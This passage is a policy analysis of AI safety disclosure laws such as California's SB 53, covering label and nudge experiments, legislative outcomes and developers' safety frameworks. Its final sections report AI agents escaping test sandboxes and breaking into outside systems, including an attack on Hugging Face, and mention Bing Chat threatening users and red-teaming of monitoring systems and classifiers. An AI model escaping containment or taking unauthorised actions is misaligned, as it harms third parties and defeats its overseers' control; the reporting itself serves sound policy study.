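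### When disclosure costs the discloser money

Survey participants don't risk their own money, so evidence from real spending is valuable. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, studied Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to creative and technical projects. From 29 August 2023, Kickstarter required creators to explain on the project page how they had used AI. They used the same difference-in-differences method as the GDPR studies, with projects that did not involve AI as the comparison group. Their sample contained 35,832 projects that closed between August 2022 and August 2024.

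After the rule, AI projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers relative to the others. The two groups had followed similar trends in the year before, which makes it more plausible that the rule caused the change. The calculation uses logarithms to limit the influence of a few very successful campaigns, so the percentages describe a typical project rather than the total money raised.

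Disclosure itself probably did not cause the whole fall. Wang and Liang identified AI projects by searching titles and descriptions for about 130 terms, such as "machine learning" and "ChatGPT". About 15% of the sample matched a term, which would be roughly 3,000 of the projects that closed after the rule, but only 1,185 of those disclosed AI use. If the other AI projects had lost nothing, the disclosing ones would have had to lose about 73% to produce the measured average. It seems more likely that backers also turned against AI projects for other reasons at about the same time, or became suspicious of projects that mentioned AI without a disclosure.

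Projects lost more if AI had done most of the work or if the disclosure was very enthusiastic. They lost less if creators explained how they used AI in detail and in a personal, credible way. In four further experiments, Wang and Liang found that people who read vague or gushing statements suspected the creator of exaggerating what the AI could do, and then doubted the creator's competence.

The study shows that a disclosure rule can change where people put their money, which most label experiments do not test. But backers moved away from projects that disclosed AI use, the opposite of what overconfidence would produce. They were buying games, gadgets and artworks, and a disclosure of AI use gave them information about the creator's effort. A statement about a model's dangerous abilities would give readers a different kind of information.

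### What readers can learn from a safety report

Label experiments are a poor guide to the effects of developer disclosure because they mostly test warnings, and safety reports are mostly reassuring. A developer that publishes a safety framework tells readers that it has looked for dangers and has a plan for dealing with them. In this respect, such a report resembles Pennycook's "TRUE" tag more than the "FALSE" one, except that the developer is assessing itself.

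*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why such documents can mislead even if every sentence is accurate. The paper studies rules on disclosing training data, especially California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of the datasets they used. It describes three gaps between what lawmakers want from disclosure and what disclosure delivers, all of which could also affect safety reports.

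The specification gap arises when a law requires developers to disclose different information from what readers need. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book needs a way to search the training data, but AB 2013 only requires the developer to publish a general description of the data. A safety report has the same problem if readers want to know how likely a model is to cause a disaster but the report describes which tests the developer ran.

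Readers can easily conclude too much from test results. If a developer tries 300 times to make a model give dangerous instructions and never succeeds, that doesn't show that the model never gives them. It could still comply with up to about 1% of similar attempts, at the usual 95% level of confidence. (The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.) At that rate, it would comply 10,000 times in a million attempts. The 1% limit is also valid only if the test resembles what users will do, and a determined attacker will look for methods that the developer did not try.

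The enforcement gap arises when nobody checks whether a disclosure is accurate. AB 2013 makes no specific agency responsible for enforcement, and outsiders with access only to the finished model can rarely verify what went into it. Shen and colleagues compare this with American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, and regulators later stopped random sampling. Shoppers who assumed that an official had checked each label were overconfident.

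Shen and colleagues also warn that enforcing disclosure can take up time officials would otherwise spend addressing more harmful practices. This would displace work within the regulator whether or not disclosure makes anyone overconfident.

An impact gap remains if readers cannot understand the information or act on it. American home buyers may receive as many as 50 disclosure forms, too many for most people to absorb. Few members of the public will read a long technical report on a model's abilities either, so its details are unlikely to make them overconfident. Hearing that the report exists may still reassure them. Shen and colleagues recommend writing data disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit groups who can interpret them for everyone else. If this worked for safety reports, a weak report would lead to critical news coverage and make the public more worried.

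The three gaps explain how overconfidence could arise, but Shen and colleagues did not measure whether it does. The label experiments recruited ordinary internet users and newspaper readers, while the readers who matter most for investment are officials, large customers and investors. Reactions to an Instagram post are weak evidence about how a procurement officer interprets a benchmark score. Expert readers might notice that a test is missing from a report, but they might also be more easily reassured because they have more reason to believe they understood the report.

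### Whether disclosure makes the discloser less careful

Disclosure can also affect how the discloser behaves. In 2005 the behavioural scientists Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each person received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. The researchers paid some advisers for accurate estimates and others for high ones. Some estimators learned about their adviser's conflict of interest, and those advisers knew in advance that they would.

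The jars contained about $18 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough. Their average guess was about $18, compared with $17 for those who did not know. Although that $18 average is close to the truth, individual guesses were further off, and estimators earned less when the conflict was disclosed.

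Cain and his colleagues suggested two reasons for the worse advice. An adviser who expects the listener to discount a suggestion may exaggerate it to compensate. Advisers may also feel free to pursue their own interests once they have given a warning, which psychologists call moral licensing. A developer might similarly decide that it can release a risky model because it has disclosed the risk.

Later experiments show that the result depends on the situation. The same three researchers again found more biased advice after disclosure in a 2011 paper. But in experiments published in 2014, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose one were more likely to avoid it. Sah reported in 2019 that disclosure could make advice less biased in settings where professional norms put the client first.

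AI developers seem closer to the advisers in the 2014 experiments, because they can change much of what they have to disclose. A developer that does not want to report a dangerous ability can try to remove it before release, which would require more safety work. But a company that depends on selling AI will always have a financial interest in calling its models safe, and the coin-jar result is a better guide to the effects of disclosing that interest. Although all these experiments involved individuals giving advice, a safety report passes through researchers, lawyers and managers who may restrain one another.

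### From beliefs to funding

A change in belief can displace investment only if it changes what people support or pay for. Two experiments suggest that it often doesn't change either. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of British adults saw an article about a proposed policy, and for half of them the article was labeled as written by AI. The label made the article seem less accurate but did not change support for the policy.

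*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found something similar in the United States. Its 1,601 participants read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest were not told who the author was. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, yet the message was about equally persuasive in all three groups.

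Neither experiment included questions about AI safety, and none of the studies of images, newsletters or Kickstarter projects measured support for alignment or security research. This work therefore provides no direct experimental evidence that labels either reduce or increase funding for such research.

Labels might have only a small effect on support for public funding of AI safety. Suppose that each additional standard deviation of trust in unlabelled images lowered that support by 10 percentage points. This figure is invented and probably too high, since someone can trust a photograph and still worry about AI. The effect that Pawelczyk and colleagues measured would then reduce support by about 0.6 points, for example from 60% to 59.4%. A survey experiment would need more than 100,000 people in each group to detect that change reliably, far more than any of these studies had.

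Safety reports could have a larger effect than labels because they are directly about safety and a few of their readers control a great deal of money. If a reassuring report led one minister to cancel a testing programme, the loss could outweigh any effect of labels on public opinion. But an alarming report could lead the same minister to expand the programme. Some of these laws require developers to disclose catastrophic risks and serious incidents, and that information probably won't always reassure readers.

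Alarm about AI does not guarantee investment in safety either. Kickstarter's backers responded to disclosure by withdrawing money from AI projects, and Adena's readers lost interest in outlets they suspected of using AI. People who become worried about AI might likewise stop using it, demand a ban or decide that nothing can be done, and none of these responses funds safety research.

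## Does passing a disclosure rule weaken support for stronger measures and research funding?

Passing a disclosure rule could reduce political support for more expensive measures, such as minimum safety standards or public research funding, if a cheap, visible measure satisfies the demand to act. This could happen even if nobody becomes overconfident about AI itself. Most experiments testing this idea concern climate policy, and their results conflict.

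### How a nudge cost a carbon tax support

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as enrolling workers in a pension by default while letting them opt out. In 2010 the behavioural economist George Loewenstein and the physician Peter Ubel warned in a newspaper article that policymakers were using nudges to avoid harder measures. Richard Thaler, who helped popularise nudges, later remarked that critics could cite no evidence beyond that article. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) say his remark prompted their six experiments.

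In the first, 201 people recruited online read about a tax of $40 per ton of carbon and a nudge that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. They then imagined they were policymakers. Half could only accept or reject the tax, and 70% of them accepted it. The others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and 55% of them chose the tax, alone or with the nudge.

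| Participants and test | Support for the tax without the nudge | Support with the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people, first experiment | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people, tax described as in the first experiment | 72% | 63% |
| The same 800, tax described as more costly | 46% | 38% |
| 802 people, energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| The same 802, pension nudge | 44% | 44% |

Each row compares randomly assigned groups, and each sample of about 800 people was split between two rows. The two falls in support in these rows were not statistically significant on their own. The pension nudge did not change support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to pass two policies at once.

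The effect also appeared among people trained in policy. The researchers recruited 641 former students of a public policy school, over half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy. Among those asked about climate, 76% supported the tax if they considered it first, and 59% if they considered the nudge first.

In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers added that the nudge would do little to reduce emissions, support for the tax was 72%. Telling people that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes raised support equally well. Neither message reduced support for the nudge.

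### Later experiments disagree

In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is that thinking about what individuals can do leaves people less attention for taxes and mandates. In five experiments on climate, finance and health, participants who had seen proposals for changing individual behaviour suggested fewer systemic reforms of their own and held individuals more responsible for the problem.

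In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in Iran and Australia and did not find it. Their first experiment, with 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students, varied how many of ten climate proposals concerned lifestyle changes. In the second, with about 625 Australian adults, some people saw only individual measures and others saw only systemic ones. All the proposals concerned energy, to make crowding out as likely as possible. Support for government action stayed high in every group.

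The results may differ because participants in the carbon tax experiments chose which policies to pass, whereas Ghasemi and colleagues asked theirs to rate their support on a scale. A person can rate two policies highly and still pass only the cheaper one, and a legislature's decision seems closer to choosing policies than to rating them.

Raimi (2021) reviews the earlier evidence in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* and concludes that the effects are often small and avoidable. People are more likely to support a second measure if they see it as similar to the first and as a further step towards the same goal, and less likely to if they think the first has nearly solved the problem. This suggests that a disclosure law could increase support for a later safety floor if politicians present it as a first step, but reduce support if they claim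 it has made AI safe.

Voluntary action by companies is a closer parallel to AI safety. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, environmental activists and government officials about modest voluntary programmes by firms to reduce environmental harm. All three groups became less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. In other experiments, announcements of new corporate practices increased support for laws requiring them, though the effect depended on people's politics.

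The voluntary programmes resemble the safety frameworks that AI developers published before any law required them. If those frameworks had already reduced demand for regulation, SB 53 might have reduced it only a little further. However, SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework, and Malhotra and colleagues found the largest effect under full participation.

### How far the climate results apply to AI

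A carbon tax raises people's own bills, which gives them a reason to hope that a nudge will be enough. The costs of minimum AI safety standards would fall first on developers, so most voters have less reason to prefer disclosure rules. Legislators have more reason, because imposing the standards would mean fighting a rich industry. Disclosure rules may therefore be more likely to weaken support for stronger measures among legislators than among the public.

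Opinion polls show strong public support for measures that go beyond disclosure. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80% of adults favoured letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. Verasight surveyed 1,690 people on 18 and 19 June, more than five months after SB 53 took effect. If support fell by 19 percentage points, the largest drop in the carbon tax experiments, a 61% majority would still be in favour.

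The poll cannot show whether SB 53 had already lowered support. But many respondents had probably never heard of the law, so it could hardly have convinced them that enough had been done.

Distrust of the industry may also limit substitution. In the same survey, 43% said that the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said they were designed mainly to protect the public. In a seven-country experiment reported in Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people choosing between packages of AI policies generally preferred public rules to self-regulation, and safety to innovation. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll report from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, respondents preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

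None of these surveys tested whether learning about a disclosure law weakens support for other measures. To test that, researchers would have to tell a random half of respondents about such a law and then ask everyone about safety floors and research funding. Public support also doesn't guarantee that a bill passes, so legislators could drop those measures entirely after passing a disclosure law, even if public support for them held steady.

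### The charge of transparency washing

The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute used the term "transparency washing" in a 2021 article about technology companies. She argued that a focus on transparency can distract from more basic questions about what the companies do and how much power they hold. Applied to AI, the charge is that a developer can publish a long safety framework and win praise for openness without changing its practices, while officials can count the publication as regulation.

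Companies also have reasons to disclose selectively. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, which might have helped other researchers. A law that lets developers decide what to include in a safety document could allow similar omissions.

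*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of academics wrote at Governor Newsom's request and published in June 2025, offers an answer to this criticism. Following the principle of "trust but verify", it recommends that the state combine disclosure with independent assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, so that outsiders can check what companies claim.

SB 53 contains whistleblower protections and incident reporting, but legislators removed a requirement for independent audits shortly before passing it. The law is therefore more open to the charge of transparency washing than the California Report is. Employees can expose a false statement only if they know about it and are willing to take the risk, whereas an auditor would routinely check for false statements.

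### Funding research when regulation is blocked

*When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) treats regulation and research funding as alternatives. Fox, who works at the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, thought that costly safety rules had little chance in early 2025. Voters told pollsters they preferred safe development to a race, but they didn't care enough to put the subject on the political agenda. Governments also feared falling behind their rivals. He proposed that safety advocates seek public money for alignment research until the politics changed.

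He expected this to be easier because research to counter cyberattacks or engineered pandemics is hard to oppose on party lines, costs little by government standards, and is open to countries without frontier developers. He defines alignment broadly and includes control research.

Fox estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on such work. He started with another researcher's estimate of $176 million for companies, universities and philanthropists, added $100 million for government AI safety institutes, and left a generous margin for error. $400 million is about 0.3% of the $131.5 billion that venture capitalists put into AI start-ups in 2024.

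Fox's "Global Alignment Fund" would draw on 11 countries that had set up AI safety institutes or promised to. Their combined GDP was about $60 trillion. If they spend 3% of it on research and development, and governments supply a fifth of that, their public research budgets total $360 billion. One per cent of that would be $3.6 billion a year, nine times his upper estimate of existing spending. The 3% is a round, illustrative figure. Fox gives a range from 0.65% in India to 4.93% in South Korea.

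The proposal rests on the claim that advocates who cannot win regulation should spend their time on something they can win. That implies a successful campaign for a disclosure law could take time from a campaign for funding. But Fox was writing about "costly safety policy", and a disclosure law is much easier to pass than a safety floor. He also doesn't show that any government spent more on research because it had failed to regulate.

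His premise may also be out of date. He expected a "wake-up moment" within one to three years, possibly a serious accident or cyberattack, after which the public would demand stronger rules. If the incidents of 2026 were that moment, advocates no longer have to choose funding on the grounds that regulation is impossible. Research funding could even support regulation because, as Fox points out, policymakers would learn something important if a large research effort failed to solve alignment.

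### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

The opposing view is that weak rules come first because they supply the evidence for strong ones. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Uncertainty about AI's risks can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing certain models, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule produces the missing information.

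They list 15 such measures, including content labels, incident reports, risk assessments and records of security practices. They argue that without a legal duty to keep records, companies have a reason to avoid writing dangers down. An engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in court, and lawyers advise companies accordingly. If the law requires records, companies can no longer avoid documenting dangers, and the prospect of scrutiny by the public or the courts gives them a reason to deal with those dangers.

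Industry critics call these measures a slippery slope towards stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that if stricter rules follow, it will be because the new information persuaded policymakers. Companies that fear this outcome evidently expect disclosure to build support for stronger measures rather than substitute for them.

The same paper also describes how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay action, which could support the displacement argument. A disclosure law could cause similar delays if legislators answered every proposal for a minimum safety standard by saying they were waiting for more reports. The law could reduce this risk by setting a date for the legislature to review the evidence or by specifying which findings would lead to further action.

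Ziosi and her co-authors write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They say California still has to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They present the law as a first step, as Raimi's review would recommend.

Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the California Report, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, went to OpenAI. Another contributor joined the California office that receives incident reports. These moves are a reason to check the argument against what legislatures did, though they don't make it wrong.

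### What legislatures did

California's attempt at a stronger law failed before the state had a disclosure law. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to undergo audits. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also made the overconfidence argument against the bill's safety requirements, warning that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models.

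SB 53 cannot have displaced a bill that had already failed. It more likely affected measures that legislators were considering at the same time.

| Measure | What it would add to disclosure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of SB 53, California | Independent audits | Legislators removed the audits before passing the bill in September 2025 |
| SB 813, California | Certification by private bodies under state supervision, with some legal protection for certified developers | Had not become law when SB 53 passed |
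| AB 1405, California | A state register and standards of conduct for AI auditors | Had not become law when SB 53 passed |
| RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025 | A ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Governor Hochul negotiated amendments based largely on SB 53 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Became law |

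New York provides the clearest sign of substitution. The legislature had passed something close to a safety floor, and California's milder law gave Governor Hochul a ready alternative. Her amendments also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to the present $1 million and $3 million. Nothing suggests that New York's voters had lost interest. The change came from bargaining between the governor, the legislature and the companies, and none of the climate experiments tested that kind of bargaining. Without California's law to copy, Hochul might have vetoed the original bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. In that case, California's example gave New York a weak law when it would otherwise have had none.

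Illinois, however, shows that a disclosure law in one state does not always prevent a stronger law in another. Ziosi and her co-authors say that California's SB 53 inspired the Illinois law, which added the audits that California had dropped.

However, neither case shows that evidence from disclosure led to stronger rules. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Illinois legislators could have read some of the safety frameworks developers published under California's law, but California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until 2027. California mainly provided a legal text that other states could copy and extend. This can still encourage stronger measures, but by a different route from the one Casper and colleagues describe.

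On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require federal testing of advanced models before release. Neither disclosures under SB 53 nor the incidents of 2026 can therefore have prompted the bill.

Support for stronger rules since then is harder to explain. Ziosi and her co-authors point to models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases, and these events would have alarmed legislators with or without a disclosure law. The Verasight survey took place before the July attack on Hugging Face, so that attack does not explain its 80%. Legislative hearings and committee analyses could show whether a stronger bill relied on facts that a company had revealed only because the law required it. If so, disclosure would have contributed to the bill. If the bill merely cited a well-known attack,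 that would be evidence that the incidents led to it.

California's SB 53 at least provides for revision by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, with the first due by January 2027. Those definitions determine which models and developers the law covers, so adopting the recommendations could extend the law to more of them without setting a minimum safety standard.

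A weak rule can also legally block stronger ones, even if support for them doesn't change. SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A federal disclosure law that overrode state laws in the same way could cancel the audits in Illinois.

### Public research money with and without disclosure laws

If disclosure laws displaced public research funding, we might expect places without them to spend more. Britain seems to fit this pattern. As of February 2025, it had adopted only one of the 15 measures in Casper and colleagues' comparison, a government AI institute. That institute has the larger of the two budgets discussed earlier, and in 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund that began with £15 million.

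The United States does not fit this pattern. Like Britain, it had an institute and no other measure fully in force at the national level, but its testing agency's budget is only about a ninth of Britain's. Neither country has a national disclosure law, so a difference that large must have other causes, such as which politicians took an interest in the subject. Canada promised its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years while its main AI bill was still before Parliament, which is closer to American spending than to British spending.

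The European Union had the most extensive rules in the same comparison, having fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and partly adopted five. Its AI Act created a need for public expertise, because officials who receive technical reports have to understand them. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing risks from general-purpose models. This money pays for testing and enforcement, and little of it may reach basic alignment research, but the Commission would have had less reason to approve it without the law.

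Four jurisdictions are too few to separate the effect of a law from differences in wealth, politics and the size of the local industry. Their budgets also cover different things. A better comparison would follow the same governments over several years and count grants for alignment and control research separately from the cost of running a regulator.

SB 53 combines disclosure rules with a plan to support research. It provides for a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers the kind of computing power that large companies have. This provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it, while the duties on developers took effect without that condition.

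## Has disclosure made AI developers invest more in safety and security?

Supporters of disclosure rules expect developers to do more safety work if they have to show it to others. OpenAI and Anthropic put more engineers on security in 2026, and both paused some training. But Anthropic began moving its engineers months before it disclosed any incident, and the other changes followed security failures that gave both companies a reason to act even if nobody outside had known. Disclosure had a more visible effect on a rival. After OpenAI announced that its models had attacked another company, Anthropic searched its own records.

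### How disclosure could raise investment

A published promise can raise investment if breaking it is expensive. Suppose a large developer would save $5 million by skipping a test it had promised in its safety framework. Even if California's Attorney General were certain to find out, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation would leave the developer $4 million better off. Any further deterrent would have to come from penalties for other violations or from lost business. The promise also has to be specific, because it is hard to prove that a company failed to take "appropriate" measures.

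Outsiders can find gaps in a developer's safety work if they see enough detail and know how to interpret it. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers unreleased versions of their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic says this work "materially improved the security of our systems". The testers had private access in both cases, and someone reading a published safety report could hardly have found the same weaknesses.

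Even reviewers with private access face limits on what they can ask and see. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a months-long METR review of the risk that developers lose control of their models. METR had to show how each question related to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff checked the answers, and the companies decided what to redact.

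Comparison with rivals can put pressure on a developer that wants to look like the most responsible company in the industry, but only if companies publish comparable information. Customers, insurers and staff must also care about what they learn and be able to act on it. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026, but customers evidently did not leave in large numbers. Its revenue for July to September was about $16.9 billion, more than the $16.3 billion that Hindustan Times reports for the first half of the year, though revenue might have grown faster without the incidents.

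An insurer can reward an AI developer's good practice with a lower premium only if it covers the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from their policies.

Staff know more than any of these groups, but they may not be able to make managers listen. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes complaints to OpenAI's leaders and board that began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, an executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security, according to one person familiar with the matter. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and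 it may have increased that spending earlier, but the timing suggests that a public failure led it to reassign more staff to security than years of private warnings had.

Employees who want to go further need legal protection. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that an engineer who sees dangerous abilities in a model during testing may have no clearly protected way to report them. It supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would protect people who report security flaws and serious dangers to the public. SB 53 also has whistleblower provisions, but it is a state law.

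### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so it did not cause these leading developers to start publishing frameworks. The law could still change what the frameworks promise and how firmly they bind the companies.

| Date | Developer | Change |
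|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks and expanded its treatment of misalignment |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | Published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 |
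| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and added public safety roadmaps and risk reports |

Companies weakened some commitments before SB 53 and at least one after it, so the law did not stop companies from weakening them. The largest such change was Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in 2023. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

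Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced a firm pledge to pause with more disclosure, the trade that critics of transparency rules fear. However, Anthropic attributed the change to competition, and nothing shows that SB 53 caused it. The law did little to prevent the change either, because a developer may revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a reason. The pledge was also part of a voluntary policy, which Anthropic had kept separate from the framework it wrote for SB 53.

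Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 even though it had already dropped the pledge, so companies do not always become less cautious when they weaken a promise. OpenAI's framework may have had more influence on what the company did. It called for safeguards during development, as well as at release, for any model with a "critical" level of dangerous ability. In August 2026 OpenAI said it required its strictest security for work on Astra, a model it had not yet released, because Astra might have reached that level in hacking. Many workloads stayed paused until they met the new standard. The published promise seems to have held back a product, but the Hugging Face attack a month earlier was an equally good reason for the same precautions.

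### Whether more open companies are safer

Two regularly published indices allow a rough comparison of AI companies' openness with their safety practices. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies from 0 to 100 on what they disclose about their models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade companies' safety practices. The table gives the December 2025 results for the seven companies in both.

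| Company | Transparency score | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the safety index) | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D |
| Meta | 31 | D |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− |
| xAI | 14 | D |

The three most open companies also have the three best safety grades. There is little pattern among the other four. DeepSeek disclosed more than twice as much as xAI by this measure but received the same grade. Some of the agreement between openness and safety grades comes from how the safety index is compiled. Its grades depend partly on the information companies share and rely heavily on public documents, so a company with excellent but secret safety practices would do badly on both measures.

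OpenAI's transparency score fell from 49 in 2024 to 35 in 2025, but its safety grade rose from C in July 2025 to C+ in December. The average transparency score across all companies also fell, from 58 to about 40, although this exaggerates the change in behaviour because the 2025 edition used new criteria and added several secretive companies. No company received more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities. These results date from just before SB 53 took effect, so they cannot measure the law's effect, but they can serve as a baseline for later editions.

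### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. Other developers then found that their own models had broken into outside systems during tests.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic starts moving about 150 product engineers. The earliest of its three incidents happens, and Anthropic does not notice |
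| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations |
| 4 August | The UK's AI Security Institute reports unauthorised actions by an Anthropic model in one of its own tests |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks |
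| 31 August | Anthropic describes its response, including the move of engineers |
| Late September | OpenAI discloses another escape and pauses training again |

The effect of publicity is easiest to trace at Anthropic. According to the software developer Willison (2026), OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own logs. The review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. Google later revealed that its Gemini models had hacked three companies during tests in May, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

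Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might not have discovered its own problem or spent anything on fixing it. After the review, Anthropic paused some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it tests models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also told outside testers to use sandboxes without internet access by default and to check the isolation before every test. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced monitoring that should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes and automatically pause a model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time.

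Anthropic's move of 150 engineers is weaker evidence that disclosure increases investment than it first appears. Anthropic described the move in its August post about the incidents, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and some coverage presented it as part of the response. But Fortune reports that the move began in April, before OpenAI's July announcement and before Anthropic had discovered its own April incident, so neither can have prompted it. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a temporary move during an earlier company-wide security push.

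The engineers went to security, reliability and privacy teams, so some may not have worked on protecting models. Even if all 150 did, they would be less than 3% of Anthropic's staff at the end of September. Axios also reports that some researchers moved from pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, to safeguards and security, while product teams paused new features. These people had worked on products and capabilities, so their move did not obviously take anyone away from alignment research.

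A training pause could delay alignment research because safety experiments also need models and computing power. OpenAI said it was prioritizing safety and alignment workloads while other workloads waited, which should reduce the delay.

The attack itself gave OpenAI enough reason to repair its systems. The victim had gone public before OpenAI announced its role, so OpenAI never knew about the attack before the public did. The effects of the incident and of publicity on OpenAI therefore cannot be separated. They are easier to separate at Anthropic, which did not respond to its April incident until OpenAI's disclosure led it to look.

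There is less evidence that a legal duty to report made a difference. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), says OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. It also says OpenAI has not disclosed whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may partly explain this. California's confidential incident reports may have led officials to press for improvements that the public cannot see.

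A duty to report also works only for incidents a company knows about. If the law had required Anthropic to report every unauthorised intrusion within a day, the April incident would still have stayed hidden until someone searched the logs. Lawmakers who want disclosure to increase security would have to require monitoring as well, which would be partly a safety floor.

### Whether ordinary security standards would have been enough

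Thallam (2026) argues in a November Lawfare article, *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, that these testing failures reflected faulty testing environments, not models outsmarting the people overseeing them. He argues that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented the failures.

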